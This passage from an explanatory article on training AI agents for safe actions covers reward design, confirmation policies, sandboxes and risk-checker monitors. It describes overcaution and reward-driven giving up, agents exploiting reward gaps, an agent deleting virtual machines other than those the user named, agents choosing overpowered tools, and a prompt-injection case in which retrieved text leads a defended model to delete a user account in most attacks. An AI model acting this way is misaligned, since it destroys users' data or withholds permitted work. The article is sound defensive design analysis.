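R = C − k · D − w · Q

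C is 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 otherwise, D is the number of destructive actions and Q is the number of questions. With the earlier values of 40 minutes for a completed task, 1,200 for a destructive action and 3 for a question, k is 30 and w is 0.075.

Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder, and the deletion has a chance p of destroying something. Going ahead earns an average reward of 1 − 30p. If the simulated user catches every mistake, asking first earns 0.925, so asking earns more when p is above 0.25%, the same threshold as before. If the simulated user is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, the threshold is again 1.8%. Training with a simulated user who never misses a mistake therefore teaches the agent to ask about risks seven times smaller than inattentive real users would justify. The developer should base the simulated user's error rate on measurements of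 real users.

This reward can also teach the agent to give up. Stopping immediately earns 0, while a run with a 20% chance of destroying something earns 1 − 30 × 0.2 = −5 on average. If early training consists entirely of such traps, the agent improves its reward fastest by doing nothing, and may never discover that checking the path earns more. With nine harmless tasks for every trap, the average chance of destruction falls to 2% and acting earns 0.4 on average, so the agent has a reason to keep working. Starting from a distilled student that already handles many of the traps also helps.

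Reinforcement learning is the best choice when a program can reliably check the result and even the prompted teacher often fails. It needs far more runs than distillation. The program also has to check both task completion and safety, because an agent will learn to exploit whatever the reward leaves out.

### Keeping some rules in the prompt

OpenAI's earlier models learned a single policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow whatever confirmation policy is in the system or developer message, in addition to a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions. This lets OpenAI correct the policy quickly and lets developers adapt it to their products.

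The change had no visible effect on OpenAI's scores for whether the model asks for confirmation when it should. GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking both scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 1.00 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for general confirmations. The card doesn't give a rate of needless confirmations, so the effect on over-caution is unknown.

A developer who distils a 3,000-token safety prompt can similarly keep a short part of it in the context. Sixty tokens are enough to name the production database and say which deletions the customer wants to be told about. Over a 200-step task, they add 12,000 tokens of input, compared with 600,000 for the full prompt. Training should also include this short prompt so that the student learns to act on it.

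### Checks outside the model

A model can still fail to follow a prompt, but a permission check blocks a forbidden command even if the model issues it. For example, Codex's default sandbox on a user's own computer restricts file edits to the current workspace and turns off network access, which enforces most of rule 5 without any training examples. If a command fails in the sandbox, the user can approve an exception. A Git server can also enforce rule 3 by rejecting force-pushes.

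Permission checks work for rules that a program can state exactly. For other rules, a developer can use a risk checker, which is a separate model that reviews each proposed action. Examples include the classifier in Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-Review. Tenten, a developer blog, gives these figures for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test.

| Model | Without Auto-Review | With Auto-Review |
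|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The figures are second-hand, and they measure unintended behaviour but not completed tasks, so they can't show the trade-off between the two. If they are right, the checker removed about 80% of the unintended behaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol but only a quarter of it in the newer GPT-6 Astra, and Astra without the checker still behaved better than Sol with it. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

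A risk checker also raises false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions, about 18% of 40-action tasks will contain at least one wrongful block. These blocks are less harmful than an agent's needless questions if, as in Claude Code, the agent can first look for another route. The checker is also easier to fix than a trained habit, because the developer can adjust its threshold in an afternoon without retraining the agent.

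### Can a model learn what it is allowed to do?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers should rely on external checks for all action safety, because training cannot provide it. The argument starts from a difference between chat and action. A harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples. The command `delete_user(7731)` is harmless or harmful depending on what the user authorised. In their notation, an action a oversteps when

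auth(a) ⊄ A

where auth(a) is the authority that the action uses and A is the authority that the user granted. Li and Zhao hold that A is absent from what the model reads. Training can then teach only surface signs of danger, such as alarming words, and the model will refuse harmless actions while missing dangerous ones that lack those signs.

Their main example is an attack hidden in retrieved content, which asks the agent to demonstrate account deletion by removing user 7731. The undefended model refuses, but a model trained against prompt injection carries out such requests in 78% of attacks because the text contains none of the phrases it learned to associate with attacks. They also cite defended agents' failures on harmless tasks, described earlier.

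Part of the argument is certainly right. Suppose a group of situations look identical to the agent, and in a share f of them the action is forbidden. Any policy must treat them alike. If the agent acts with probability a, then

- it oversteps in a · f of the cases, and
- it stops needlessly in (1 − a)(1 − f) of them.

With f at 5%, an agent that always acts oversteps in 5% of cases. To get this down to 1%, it has to stop in 80% of all cases, including 76% where stopping is needless. Whatever the training method, these numbers change only if the agent has more information.

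The argument is weak where it claims that the information is always missing. The command does not show whether the user authorized it, but the model reads much more than its own command. Four kinds of cases need separate treatment.

**The user states the authority.** "Delete `build/`" gives explicit permission, so the agent only has to read it. The agent can still act wrongly, as in the virtual-machine incident from the GPT-5.6 card, where the user named three machines and the agent picked three others. Better training might have prevented that, and so would a check that compared each machine's number with the user's list.

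The agent can look up the information it needs to judge a request. For example, a connection file may identify a database as test or production. To keep both kinds of error as low as it did on the *BLINDSPOT* benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol must have used evidence about what the user was allowed to request. Training is good at teaching habits such as looking for this evidence before acting.

Nothing in the project shows whether the user still needs `results_old/`. Li and Zhao's conclusion holds here in its strict form, since no amount of training can give the agent that information. Training can still teach the agent to ask. An external check has the same limitation, because someone must specify A for it too. Li and Zhao list this as an open problem, including how much authority a system can infer and how much people must declare.

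Forged approvals are the strongest case for enforcement outside the model. An attacker can write "the manager approved this" into a file. The model has only this text to go on, while an outside check can compare the claim with a record of real approvals.

Li and Zhao also cite a study in which undefended models often chose tools with more power than the task required, and used only the necessary power throughout in fewer than 15% of requests. They attribute this to the missing authority, but they describe a simpler mechanism. Narrow tools require details such as a folder or an account, while broad tools require few or none and so are easier to call. A developer can change that by offering a narrow tool that is just as easy to call, such as one that deletes only regenerable build output.

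The argument is therefore a convincing warning against treating training as a guarantee, but it does not show that training is useless. Li and Zhao go further and see external enforcement as a reason to remove defences from the model. That would risk data loss, because permission checks cover only what someone has specified, and risk checkers miss some dangerous commands. For example, a sandbox that allows edits in the project folder won't stop an agent from overwriting a notebook saved there that morning.

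### Where each rule belongs

Training suits rules that depend on evidence the agent can find, that stay the same for every customer, and that agents can violate in ways too varied for a program to list. A prompt is better for facts and preferences that differ between customers or change from week to week. An automated check should enforce any rule whose violations code can identify exactly, especially when a single violation would do serious harm.

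Applied to the sample prompt, this gives the following division.

| Rule | Main place | What the others add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up before overwriting or deleting | Check: automatic snapshots | Training for places without snapshots, such as remote servers |
| 2. Ask before deleting, with exceptions | Training, with matched pairs | A prompt for how often this customer wants questions |
| 3. Never force-push | Check on the Git server | One line in the prompt, so the agent plans around the block |
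| 4. Print the path before a recursive deletion | Training | A check that resolves the real target before the command runs |
| 5. Stay inside the project folder | Check: sandbox | A prompt listing any extra folders |
| 6. Never empty a production table | Check: no production password | A prompt naming the databases, and training to look them up |
| 7. Keep the user's changes | Training, probably by reinforcement learning | Snapshots, so the user can recover from a mistake |
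| 8. Finish the task | Training, through the reward and ordinary tasks | A prompt stating what the user has already approved |

Enforcing a rule with an automated check also makes the distillation set less likely to teach over-caution. Once the server rejects force-pushes, the developer can drop most of the trajectories in which the agent hesitates over Git commands, so the student has fewer chances to learn that hesitation as a general habit. Rules 2 and 8 are the hardest to place because they conflict with each other and no program can resolve the conflict, so most of the training examples should cover them.
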